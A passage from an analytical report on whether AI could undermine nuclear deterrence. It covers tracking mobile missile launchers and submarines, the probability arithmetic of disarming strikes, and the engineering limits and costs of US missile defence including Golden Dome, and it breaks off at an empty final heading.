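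Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, used this reasoning to test whether China's DF-31 missile could survive by moving. The DF-31's launcher is just small enough for ordinary roads, so an attacker needs to cover only the roads inside the circle, unless they are so dense that covering them means covering the whole circle. Li assumed that the United States could see every launcher when it fired its missiles, which would take 14 minutes to arrive. In the table, the lower figures are for China's average road density and the higher ones for a very dense network. The last column extends Li's results to a larger force.

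| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed per launcher | For Li's 20 launchers | For 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2–4 | 40–80 | 200–400 |
| 40 km/h | 8–16 | 160–320 | 800–1,600 |
| 90 km/h | 40–80 | 800–1,600 | 4,000–8,000 |

Li concluded that 20 launchers could not survive by movement alone, because the United States then had about 3,000 warheads on its missiles. Three of the inputs have since changed in China's favour. The United States now deploys 1,770 warheads, although it could load more from its stockpile. China probably has closer to 100 mobile intercontinental launchers than 20. Li also assumed that China would have no effective early warning for ten to fifteen years, a period that has now passed. If the launchers moved at 40 km/h, destroying 100 of them and 300 silos would take 1,400 to 2,200 warheads, so an American attack might need more warheads than the United States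 deploys and leave nothing to deter Russia.

Li's figures also assume that the attacker sighted the launcher just before firing. If the sighting was an hour old, t rises from 14 minutes to 74. At 40 km/h, the area the launcher could have reached grows from about 270 square kilometres to 7,600, and the number of warheads needed to attack it rises from eight to at least 220. No existing arsenal has enough warheads to attack 100 launchers that way.

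An attacker could avoid the barrage by updating each missile in flight with the launcher's latest position. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with them or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer once released, about ten minutes after launch. To use live tracking, an attacker would therefore have to build many new long-range missiles.

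### What AI can add to the search

AI image analysis mainly reduces t. If the hour's delay in the last example came from people looking through satellite pictures, and software could do the same work in one minute, the area would shrink from 7,600 square kilometres to about 310. Software could also narrow the search inside the circle. *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), an unsigned research proposal on the Stanton Foundation's website, describes tracking as a set of probabilities that the attacker keeps updating. Even a satellite pass that finds nothing rules out some routes. AI should be good at combining thousands of such clues.

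Software can analyse only the pictures that satellites take, and ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these occur together for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but continuous coverage requires many of them. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office in which 21 large satellites could image a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on the launchers they found in a doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). Tracking the launchers required 50 or more satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

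Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of how fast small radar satellites survey ground implies that the price of covering a given area has fallen by half at most since 2007. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, while the large ones in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion each. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the small ones survey ground about 100 times more slowly, so matching one large satellite would take a hundred of them, at a cost of $0.5 billion to $1 billion. A larger number of satellites does leave fewer gaps, and they think hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently. AI-run factories might lower the price further, but other countries would see the launches.

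Until then, gaps in satellite coverage matter a lot, because anyone can predict where a satellite will be. The Stanton proposal points out that in a gap of tens of minutes, a launcher can drive tens of kilometres and hide before the next pass. The attacker then loses track of it until it comes out of hiding. To strike the whole force at once, the attacker would have to keep track of every launcher for days or weeks. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies underestimated the difficulty because they assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly.

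The attacker also has to recognise the launchers it sees. Fetter and Sankaran give an example in which software mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. In a large country, that could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, or 10,000 for a force of 100 launchers. Looking again would remove many of these mistakes, but not those caused by a good disguise. They also describe a US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle. When its developers tested it from another angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. The test was in 2021 and today's models are far more capable, so that accuracy figure is a poor guide to what AI could do now. The program's overconfidence is more relevant, because nobody has pictures of how a rival would hide its launchers in a war.

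### How the defender makes the search harder

Some countermeasures are simple. Li describes Chinese launchers using nets that distort their heat signature. Li also calculates that a passing radar satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing a launcher on a street beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. A radar set to detect movement loses track of a launcher when it stops.

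A defender can also make real launchers look like something common. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of similar lorries were on Soviet roads, and nobody could have told them apart in satellite images. A defender could also surround each real radio transmitter with hundreds of cheap fakes and use AI to make the fakes' messages convincing.

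China also has tunnels. According to a 2020 report by Liu Zhen in the *South China Morning Post*, Wang Xiangsui, a retired senior colonel, said a vast network of tunnels for moving and protecting missiles helped guarantee China's ability to hit back. Wang had an obvious interest in saying so. Tunnels prevent satellites from following a launcher, but their entrances are fixed, and an attacker that had located the entrances could watch them or try to seal them.

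Finally, the defender can attack or jam the satellites. In the 21-satellite radar system that Li analysed, each satellite watches a given point for about 13 minutes before the next takes over. Jamming two in a row would give a launcher 26 unobserved minutes, enough to drive 17 kilometres at 40 km/h. Destroying satellites works well against a few dozen expensive ones but less well against thousands of small ones, which Fetter and Sankaran expect their owner to replace quickly.

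FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls this contest coevolution, because each side's improvements change what the other has to do. pimpale expects the state with better AI to win it by finding answers to countermeasures faster than the defender can invent them. That is plausible for software, but less convincing when a defender can answer a new satellite network with nets, fake lorries and better-chosen roads. MacDonald's thesis found that the effective countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles much. Lieber and Press are more pessimistic about hiding, but they also think the strongest countries can keep a survivable force and that weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so.

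### From one launcher to a hundred

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five will survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
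| 0.9995 | 0.05 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of leaving no surviving launchers, the attacker can miss only one launcher in 2,000 on average. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99.95 per cent means cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, so the last few launchers could take longer to deal with than all the others.

Real errors would often be correlated. Suppose the tracking system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time a hidden flaw makes it miss everything. Five launchers still survive on average, but the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 100. Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely than the table suggests, but failure much worse. A leader who could accept a handful of retaliatory missiles would prefer independent errors, while one who could not accept any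 might prefer correlated ones.

Correlation also limits what better weapons can achieve. Suppose the attacker has a 0.9995 chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival has a disguise new to the attacker's software, which would hide 30 launchers. The chance of no survivors is then about 93 per cent, and better missiles cannot raise it above 98 per cent. To do better, the attacker would have to learn about the disguise, which spies might do more quickly than engineers.

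### The limits of the models

People outside government have to guess at the most important inputs, including how reliable the missiles are, how much blast a silo can withstand and how much the best satellites can detect. Small errors in these make a large difference. If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo rather than 90, an attack with two warheads on each of 300 silos leaves 12 survivors instead of three. Governments have better data on their own weapons, but they too must estimate the other side's. Li writes that China keeps the number of its fixed missiles secret for this reason. A launcher the attacker doesn't know about survives however accurate the warheads are.

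Models of a surprise strike may also combine conditions that could not occur together. An attacker that needs hundreds of radar satellites and a new kind of missile will spend years building them in view of its rival. By the time they were ready, the rival might have more launchers on the road and a faster procedure for launching on warning. Modeling the attacker's future weapons against the rival's current forces and procedures therefore makes the strike look easier than it would be. The main exception is a breakthrough in software alone.

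Nobody has ever attacked a nuclear arsenal on this scale, so there are no results to check the models against. Fetter and Sankaran describe how, when the American Patriot missile-defence system was used against real Iraqi missiles in 1991, the missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused the system. Engineers had to make eleven changes to the software before it worked. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would not get a second attempt. To show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that it could destroy each launcher with probability 0.9995, the attacker would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a miss. In peacetime, those trials could include only the countermeasures its rival had already revealed.

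## Studies of whether submarines can be found

Satellites that might track a mobile launcher are of little use against a submerged submarine, so an attacker needs other ways to find SSBNs. Three recent studies differ on whether new technology will provide them. Two, published in 2025 and 2026, predict that well-hidden submarines will stay hidden for at least the next two decades. The third, from 2020, predicts that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s.

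### Why submarines are hard to find

An SSBN is about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide, and American ones patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar because salt makes it conduct electricity. Light goes further, but even clear water removes nearly all of it within a few hundred metres. That leaves sound, which travels much further than either, as Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, explains.

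Sound is still an unreliable way to find submarines. According to measurements collected in Tom Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that sonar ranges will shrink in most areas as the oceans warm.

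Submarines have become very quiet because builders isolate the machinery from the hull and design quieter propellers. In 2009 a British and a French SSBN collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard it is for one modern submarine to detect another.

### From a contact to an attack

In a disarming strike, the attacker must detect every submarine at sea, locate it, track it, and have a weapon close enough to destroy it before it can fire. Stefanick's study covers the first three steps but not weapons, so even his figures understate the task.

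False alarms are a problem at sea as well as on land. Suppose a sensor network checks 30 million square kilometres of ocean, one square kilometre at a time, and mistakes one empty square in a million for a submarine. Each pass would still produce about 30 false contacts, more than the number of SSBNs any country has. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power.

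A single detection of a submarine also goes out of date, as a sighting of a mobile launcher does. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 80 square kilometres after half an hour, and within about 180,000 after a day. But submarines are slower than launchers, so an attacker that could get a new position every half-hour would have solved most of this problem.

Stefanick calculates how long it would take to find the boats without any such help. Ten American attack submarines search for five Russian or Chinese SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each searcher moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Together the ten would cover the whole area in 63 days. If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would then be complete, but a moving boat can slip into water that a searcher has already checked.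 The chance of having found a given boat after time t is then roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the 63 days needed to cover the area once. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 180 days, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent. Extending the formula, a 99 per cent chance of finding all five would take about 13 months.

Stefanick's assumptions favour the searchers, who know which region each SSBN is patrolling, get no false alarms and are not hunted themselves. They would also have to keep following the first boats they found while looking for the others. He concludes that the most plausible plan is to follow each SSBN continuously from peacetime onwards, as American submarines did with many Soviet ones during the Cold War. The chance of success also depends heavily on the number of boats at sea. With only one SSBN on patrol,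 the same search would have about a 60 per cent chance of success after 60 days.

### Three assessments

Stefanick's main argument is that the technologies for finding submarines help the side protecting them at least as much as the side hunting them. An attack submarine looking for an SSBN in defended waters may itself pass within range of a sensor on the seabed. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to find the hunter on any given day as the hunter is to find the SSBN, the defender will find the hunter first 75 per cent of the time. In five independent searches of this kind, the chance that the hunter finds the SSBN first every time is about one in a thousand. Even after a hunter finds an SSBN, the SSBN can lead it past the defender's sensors. Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

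Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used order-of-magnitude calculations to test whether each proposed sensor could work at all. Such calculations are rough, but they can show when a method falls short by a factor of a thousand. In a seminar on the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum sensors and better acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026) finds that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be incremental. Sanchez thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

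Sanchez based that conclusion on what researchers have shown AI can do in unclassified work, but navies keep their best sonar results secret. The conclusion also applies only to SSBN forces that can survive now, so it does not show that a noisy submarine is safe.

In *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues held a workshop and broke the question of whether submarines can be found into ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors. They estimated how strongly progress on each issue would affect the others, added ratings based on 16 publications, and combined everything using software made for intelligence analysts. They arrived at an 80 per cent chance that the oceans would be transparent by the 2050s. The figure ranged from 71 to 88 per cent when they left out the effects of geography or of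 progress in hiding submarines.

Those percentages depend almost entirely on the opinions fed into the model. The workshop judged that if sensors based on new science could detect the next generation of quiet submarines, they would be 90 per cent likely to lead to effective ocean sensing. The dispute is over whether such sensors can exist, and nearly all the ratings relevant to that question were also optimistic. One 2015 think-tank report supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues, so an error in it would have affected most of the model. Bradbury and colleagues also count an ocean as transparent if large objects in it can be detected, which is far less demanding than tracking every SSBN at once.

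The Australian study is still a useful reminder that nobody can list the sensors of the 2050s. But people have long expected a breakthrough. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, and calls the fear partly unfalsifiable. Sanchez and Stefanick offer much better evidence on sensors that physicists can already describe, because readers can check their calculations.

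### What each method could do

**Passive sonar** listens for a submarine's own noise without giving away the listener. A 2021 Chinese naval study, which Stefanick cites, estimated that a large American seabed array near the Miyako Strait, which is 250 kilometres wide, could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres. A ship towing a smaller array would have to be within about 6 kilometres. AI can pick out faint patterns, compare many hydrophones and save human analysts much work. It cannot recover information that background noise has destroyed, and published neural-network detectors still get worse as the signal weakens. Stefanick's review of AI is already dated, since he submitted it for official clearance by early 2024, but his point about data holds up better. Software needs recordings of real submarines in the waters where it will be used, and the country that owns those waters can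 collect far more of them. A defender can also play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and AI can make the imitation more convincing.

**Active sonar** sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it works even on a silent submarine. Because the pulse has to travel out and back, the submarine can hear it from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo. Stefanick gives ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of sonar in the Yellow Sea. AI could help by coordinating many transmitters and silent receivers, but it cannot hide the pulses. Being heard is a serious problem for an intruder, though it matters little to a country guarding its own waters.

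**Wake detection** looks for the disturbance a submarine leaves on the surface. American and Soviet scientists have studied doing this with satellite radar since the 1970s. Chinese simulations cited by Stefanick and published American work both indicate that it can succeed in the right conditions. The chance of success drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, if the wind is strong, or if the radar is on a satellite rather than an aircraft. SSBNs on patrol are both slow and deep. AI might recognise a wake that people would miss, but surface ships and waves produce many similar patterns, and software cannot detect a wake that never reaches the surface.

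**Lasers** can probe the upper ocean from above, and Bradbury and colleagues cite a Chinese project to use satellite lasers to find submarines as deep as 500 metres. If clear water removes 95 per cent of the light over 100 metres, only 0.25 per cent returns from a depth of 100 metres, and about one part in ten trillion from 500 metres. Even for shallow depths, Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a 2-kilowatt laser to search a single line along its path. By extension, landing three pulses on a submarine anywhere in a strip 10 kilometres wide would take about 100 kilowatts, ten times the minimum he gives for a laser weapon. Clouds also cover 50 to 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait, and they block the laser regardless of the algorithm used to process its signal.

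**Magnetic sensors** detect the way a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. They work at about one kilometre, and some claims for quantum versions reach six. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so the signal at six kilometres is 216 times weaker than at one. In April 2025 Chinese researchers reported testing a quantum magnetometer on a drone. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, says that tracking submarines this way would require a huge network of sensors in places such as the Taiwan Strait. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, points out that submarines are also hard to distinguish from natural magnetic noise. AI could subtract some of that noise, whereas a more sensitive instrument alone would only measure the noise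 more precisely.

**Uncrewed vehicles** are a way to carry sensors rather than a new kind of sensor. Stefanick doubts that they could follow American SSBNs across an ocean. A vehicle running low on energy would have to call another to take over, and it could not predict where that would happen, so vehicles would have to be spread across the whole area. If a vehicle can call another 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres takes one vehicle per 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 in all, plus many more in transit or repair. AI could let the vehicles navigate and cooperate without people, but better navigation would not reduce the number needed, which depends on how far they can communicate without being heard.

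China's newest vehicles may weaken that argument, because a vehicle that lasts for a whole patrol does not need a relay. Horowitz reports that China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea in autumn 2025, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. If that range held at 10 km/h, one vehicle could follow a submarine for 77 days. Stefanick used a Chinese estimate that a smaller vehicle would last about 12 days at a similar speed. But he notes that today's long-range vehicles depend on loud diesel engines. A small reactor would need the same quieting as a modern submarine's, and would make the vehicle nearly as expensive as an attack submarine.

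China wants to connect all these sensors in a network called "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz says it would include seabed listening posts, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI software called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine the data. David Stupples, quoted in Asia Times, thinks AI could do that well enough to predict where submarines will go and make the oceans transparent. Horowitz, however, says the system is still at the research and prototype stage, and that AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is difficult. He does think the network could become a serious threat to American attack submarines near China, which has the advantage of geography there.

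### Why the answer differs by country

American SSBNs are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they can go straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific. Their patrol areas are about ten times larger than Russian or Chinese ones, so Stefanick's search would take about ten times as long. An attacker would also have to operate thousands of kilometres from its own bases. The United States therefore has little need to escort its SSBNs in deep water, although it does protect them as they leave port.

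Russia keeps its SSBNs in defended areas close to home, known as bastions, mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. Its newer boats may be almost as quiet as American ones. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases, which makes listening harder for everyone. Russia is also developing the Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle with a range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Russia's weakness is that, since Finland joined NATO, some of its most important submarine bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory.

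China's submarines are the most uncertain case. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated its Jin-class SSBNs as noisier than Russia's Akula attack submarines, though later versions are reportedly quieter. American and Japanese sensors monitor the exits to the Pacific. A retired senior US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were too quiet for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow every one from the moment it left port.

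Hunting Russian and Chinese SSBNs would take up much of the American attack submarine fleet. The United States had 50 attack submarines at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick's example uses ten against Russia and ten against China, which is 40 per cent of the fleet and a larger share of the submarines not under repair. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would also want these submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers. China could fill its bastions with mines, decoys and sensors. Stefanick expects this to protect its SSBNs fairly well, but says the outcome depends partly on how many submarines the United States is willing to commit.

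### If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster

These forecasts assume something like the normal pace of research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, putting it 50 years beyond the technology expected when America's new Columbia-class submarines retire. The last of the twelve submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. They present this as a thought experiment and give no evidence that it will happen.

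Taken literally, a tenfold speedup starting in 2030 would greatly shorten the timelines in existing forecasts. Stefanick's 20-year outlook runs to 2045, but the last 15 years of technical change it covers would take only 18 months, ending in the middle of 2031. The transparent oceans that Bradbury and colleagues expect in the 2050s would arrive in 2032 or 2033.

But faster research does not increase detection range in proportion. The table shows how far each method would reach if it could use a signal 10 or 1,000 times weaker relative to the background. The figures come from simple textbook rules for how signals fade, and real oceans would often give different results. The starting depth for lasers is only an example.

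| Method | Starting range | With a signal 10 times weaker | With a signal 1,000 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | 10 km | 32 km | 320 km |
| Active sonar | 5 km | 9 km | 28 km |
| Magnetic sensor | 1 km | 2.2 km | 10 km |
| Laser | 100 m deep | 140 m deep | 215 m deep |

A tenfold gain in passive sonar would cut the time for one full sweep of a bastion from 63 days to 20, which would help an attacker but not make a disarming strike practical. A thousandfold gain would cut it to two days, which would be very dangerous for the defender. Changes that large do happen; Bradbury and colleagues say Western submarines became harder to hear by "some orders of magnitude" during the Cold War.

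Magnetic sensors could matter even more, because aircraft can carry them. A drone flying at 500 km/h with a sensor that detects submarines 10 kilometres away would search 10,000 square kilometres an hour, 50 times as much as one of Stefanick's submarines. A hundred such drones could cover 30 million square kilometres in 30 hours. This may be the most worrying case for American SSBNs, since no air defences protect the middle of the Pacific. Such a search would require AI to remove almost all the natural magnetic noise, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

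Faster research would probably overcome some barriers. AI could write better signal-processing software, design quieter vehicles and improve their batteries. It might also find a way for them to communicate secretly over longer distances. Raising that distance from 10 kilometres to 100 would cut Stefanick's estimate from 100,000 vehicles to 1,000.

Ocean noise is harder to reduce. Engineers can average some of it out by adding hydrophones, but even in the ideal case, a thousandfold gain takes a thousand times as many. The ocean also distorts sound over distance and time, so the real gain is smaller. Much of the work is then manufacturing equipment and installing it at sea. Researchers would also need to test their systems against the rival's submarines, and the rival decides when those go to sea.

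Building on that scale would give the rival time to react. pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting weapons as data centres, but radar and laser satellites would be harder to hide because they emit detectable signals. The rival could respond with jammers and decoys without first replacing its submarines. A Columbia-class submarine may stay in service for decades, but the navy can change its patrol areas and defences much sooner.

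The least visible advance would be better software for existing sensors. It would threaten China more than the United States, because American and allied arrays already cover the routes out of China's bastions, while an attacker looking for American SSBNs would still have to build a sensor network across two oceans. The United States would still need a weapon near every Chinese SSBN at sea, and better software would not add attack submarines to its fleet.

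## Engineering and cost studies of missile defence

An attacker that missed a submarine or a few mobile launchers would have to stop their missiles in flight. The United States has spent about $400 billion over more than 65 years trying to build such a defence. In the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of physicists and engineers concluded that none of the resulting systems had been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The panel expected American capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years. It considered only North Korea's missiles, which are much easier to stop than Russia's or China's. However, its forecast does not account for AI speeding up the engineering.

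### Three chances to intercept a missile

An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and a defender can try to stop it in any of three phases.

The boost phase is the three to five minutes after launch when a missile's engines are burning. The missile is bright and still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But the interceptor has to arrive before the engines stop, so it must start nearby. Ships and aircraft can get close to North Korea, but not to missile fields deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in orbit can pass over those fields, but at any moment most of them are elsewhere.

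In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That may be long enough for more than one attempt to intercept them, and interceptors at one or two sites can protect a whole country. Midcourse defence is vulnerable to decoys, though, because without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys and exposes the warhead, but the interceptor has to be close to what it protects. pimpale describes the Sprint, an American interceptor of the 1960s that accelerated at about 100 times the force of gravity. Its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries. If one battery could protect everything within 50 kilometres, covering the continental United States would take about 1,000 batteries.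 A government could choose to defend only its largest cities, but the enemy could then target other cities.

### Decoys and the 44 interceptors

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system that protects the American mainland against ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each carrying a small vehicle that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. It has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999 (55 per cent).

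If the operators fire four interceptors at each warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so they stop the warhead about 96 per cent of the time. But 44 interceptors then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 per cent.

The 96 per cent figure assumes that the interceptors fail independently, for instance because a different part breaks in each. But they may all fail for the same reason. If the enemy's decoys fooled every interceptor one time in four, and each interceptor had a 73 per cent chance of hitting the rest of the time, a single interceptor would still succeed 55 per cent of the time, as in the tests. Four would succeed only 75 per cent of the time, and firing more would hardly raise that figure.

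The test record is also weak evidence of how well the interceptors would work in a real attack. With only twenty tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The American Physical Society panel adds that the Pentagon designed the tests to succeed. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly. When they included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to tell them apart by that difference.

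The panel's account of midcourse defence draws on earlier work by its co-chair, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists. An interceptor's sensors detect the warhead and the objects around it as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. The enemy can release metal-coated balloons that resemble warheads, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles a decoy. If four interceptors were fired at each object, one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44. An enemy could also explode a nuclear weapon in space, creating a cloud of charged gas hundreds of kilometres wide that would block the main tracking radars.

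Israel's defences have done better, but against easier targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* assessment argues that their record doesn't show that a national shield against ICBMs would work. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half failed on their own. The assessment estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest, and that about ten warheads hit their targets. That was a successful defence against conventional warheads, but it would have been a catastrophe if the warheads had been nuclear.

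### Where the figure of 1,600 interceptors comes from

Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles before they release their decoys, but a country would need a great many of them. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites estimates as high as 1,600 interceptors for every incoming missile. The figure comes from the physicists' panel, which calculated it both for a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel ICBM, and for four liquid-fuel Hwasong-15s launched together.

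| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit if they fire automatically | If someone has 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The two missiles differ so much because the Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and the Hwasong-18 for about 170. After the system detects and tracks the launch, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 120 to reach a Hwasong-18. Allowing for the time it takes to accelerate, an interceptor can travel about half as far against the Hwasong-18, so it covers a quarter of the area and the defender needs four times as many interceptors.

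Nearly all of the 1,600 interceptors would be out of range of any one missile, and they would also guard against launches elsewhere. After about 200 seconds, others would move into position. If a rival adds missiles to a salvo from one place, each extra solid-fuel missile requires another 1,600 interceptors.

The table also shows that removing 30 seconds of human judgement cuts the constellation needed against solid-fuel missiles by more than half. AI could help speed up the decision without more hardware. But Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) warn in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a system that fired within 15 seconds of a launch might attack peaceful space rockets.

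A rival can undo such gains by making its missiles burn faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile only 5 per cent heavier than normal could finish burning in 100 seconds. They calculate that defending against just four such missiles from one North Korean base would take more than 5,000 interceptors. Defending against the 110 silos in China's Hami field would take several thousand interceptors under their most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands under less generous ones. China could also launch cheap unarmed rockets to make the defender waste interceptors.

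### What a national shield would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defence system of the kind President Trump has ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of that. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the system would have 7,800 of these interceptors, which together could engage only ten missiles at once. Each would last about five years in its low orbit, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would mean building about 31,000. They would cost an average of roughly $23 million each, including development and launch.

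Another estimate is about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense gives it as $3.6 trillion, for what it calls an expansive approach. This is probably the top of a range that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute published in 2025, which began at about $250 billion for a much more limited defence. The large totals therefore differ partly because they describe different systems. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that even the CBO's version might not stop a major attack by Russia or China.

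C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes older studies that put the cost of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors at $264 billion to $831 billion. Launch made up $116 billion to $335 billion of that, so even free launches would have left more than half the cost. The price of an interceptor is very uncertain. Stein and colleagues found evidence for figures from $1.3 million to more than $110 million each.

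### Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump's January 2025 order called for a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. In May 2025 he said the system, now named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

The schedule has since slipped, and the plan's first stage is more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to guard against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. By 2035 it would complete a second stage that uses new technology such as directed-energy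 weapons. Even if the second stage delivers everything the original order called for, it will be about six years late. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

Testing is at an early stage. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In August, Guetlein announced that 12 companies developing space-based interceptors had passed ground tests of propulsion and data transfer from sensors. Flight tests begin in 2027, when the companies must show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Pentagon will award production contracts only if it judges a full constellation feasible. The tests so far do not yet confirm the claim by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that a layered defence including interceptors in space is "achievable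 today".

Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. By August 2026 the Golden Dome programme had committed 90 per cent of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve it.

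### Whether AI could reverse the cost advantage

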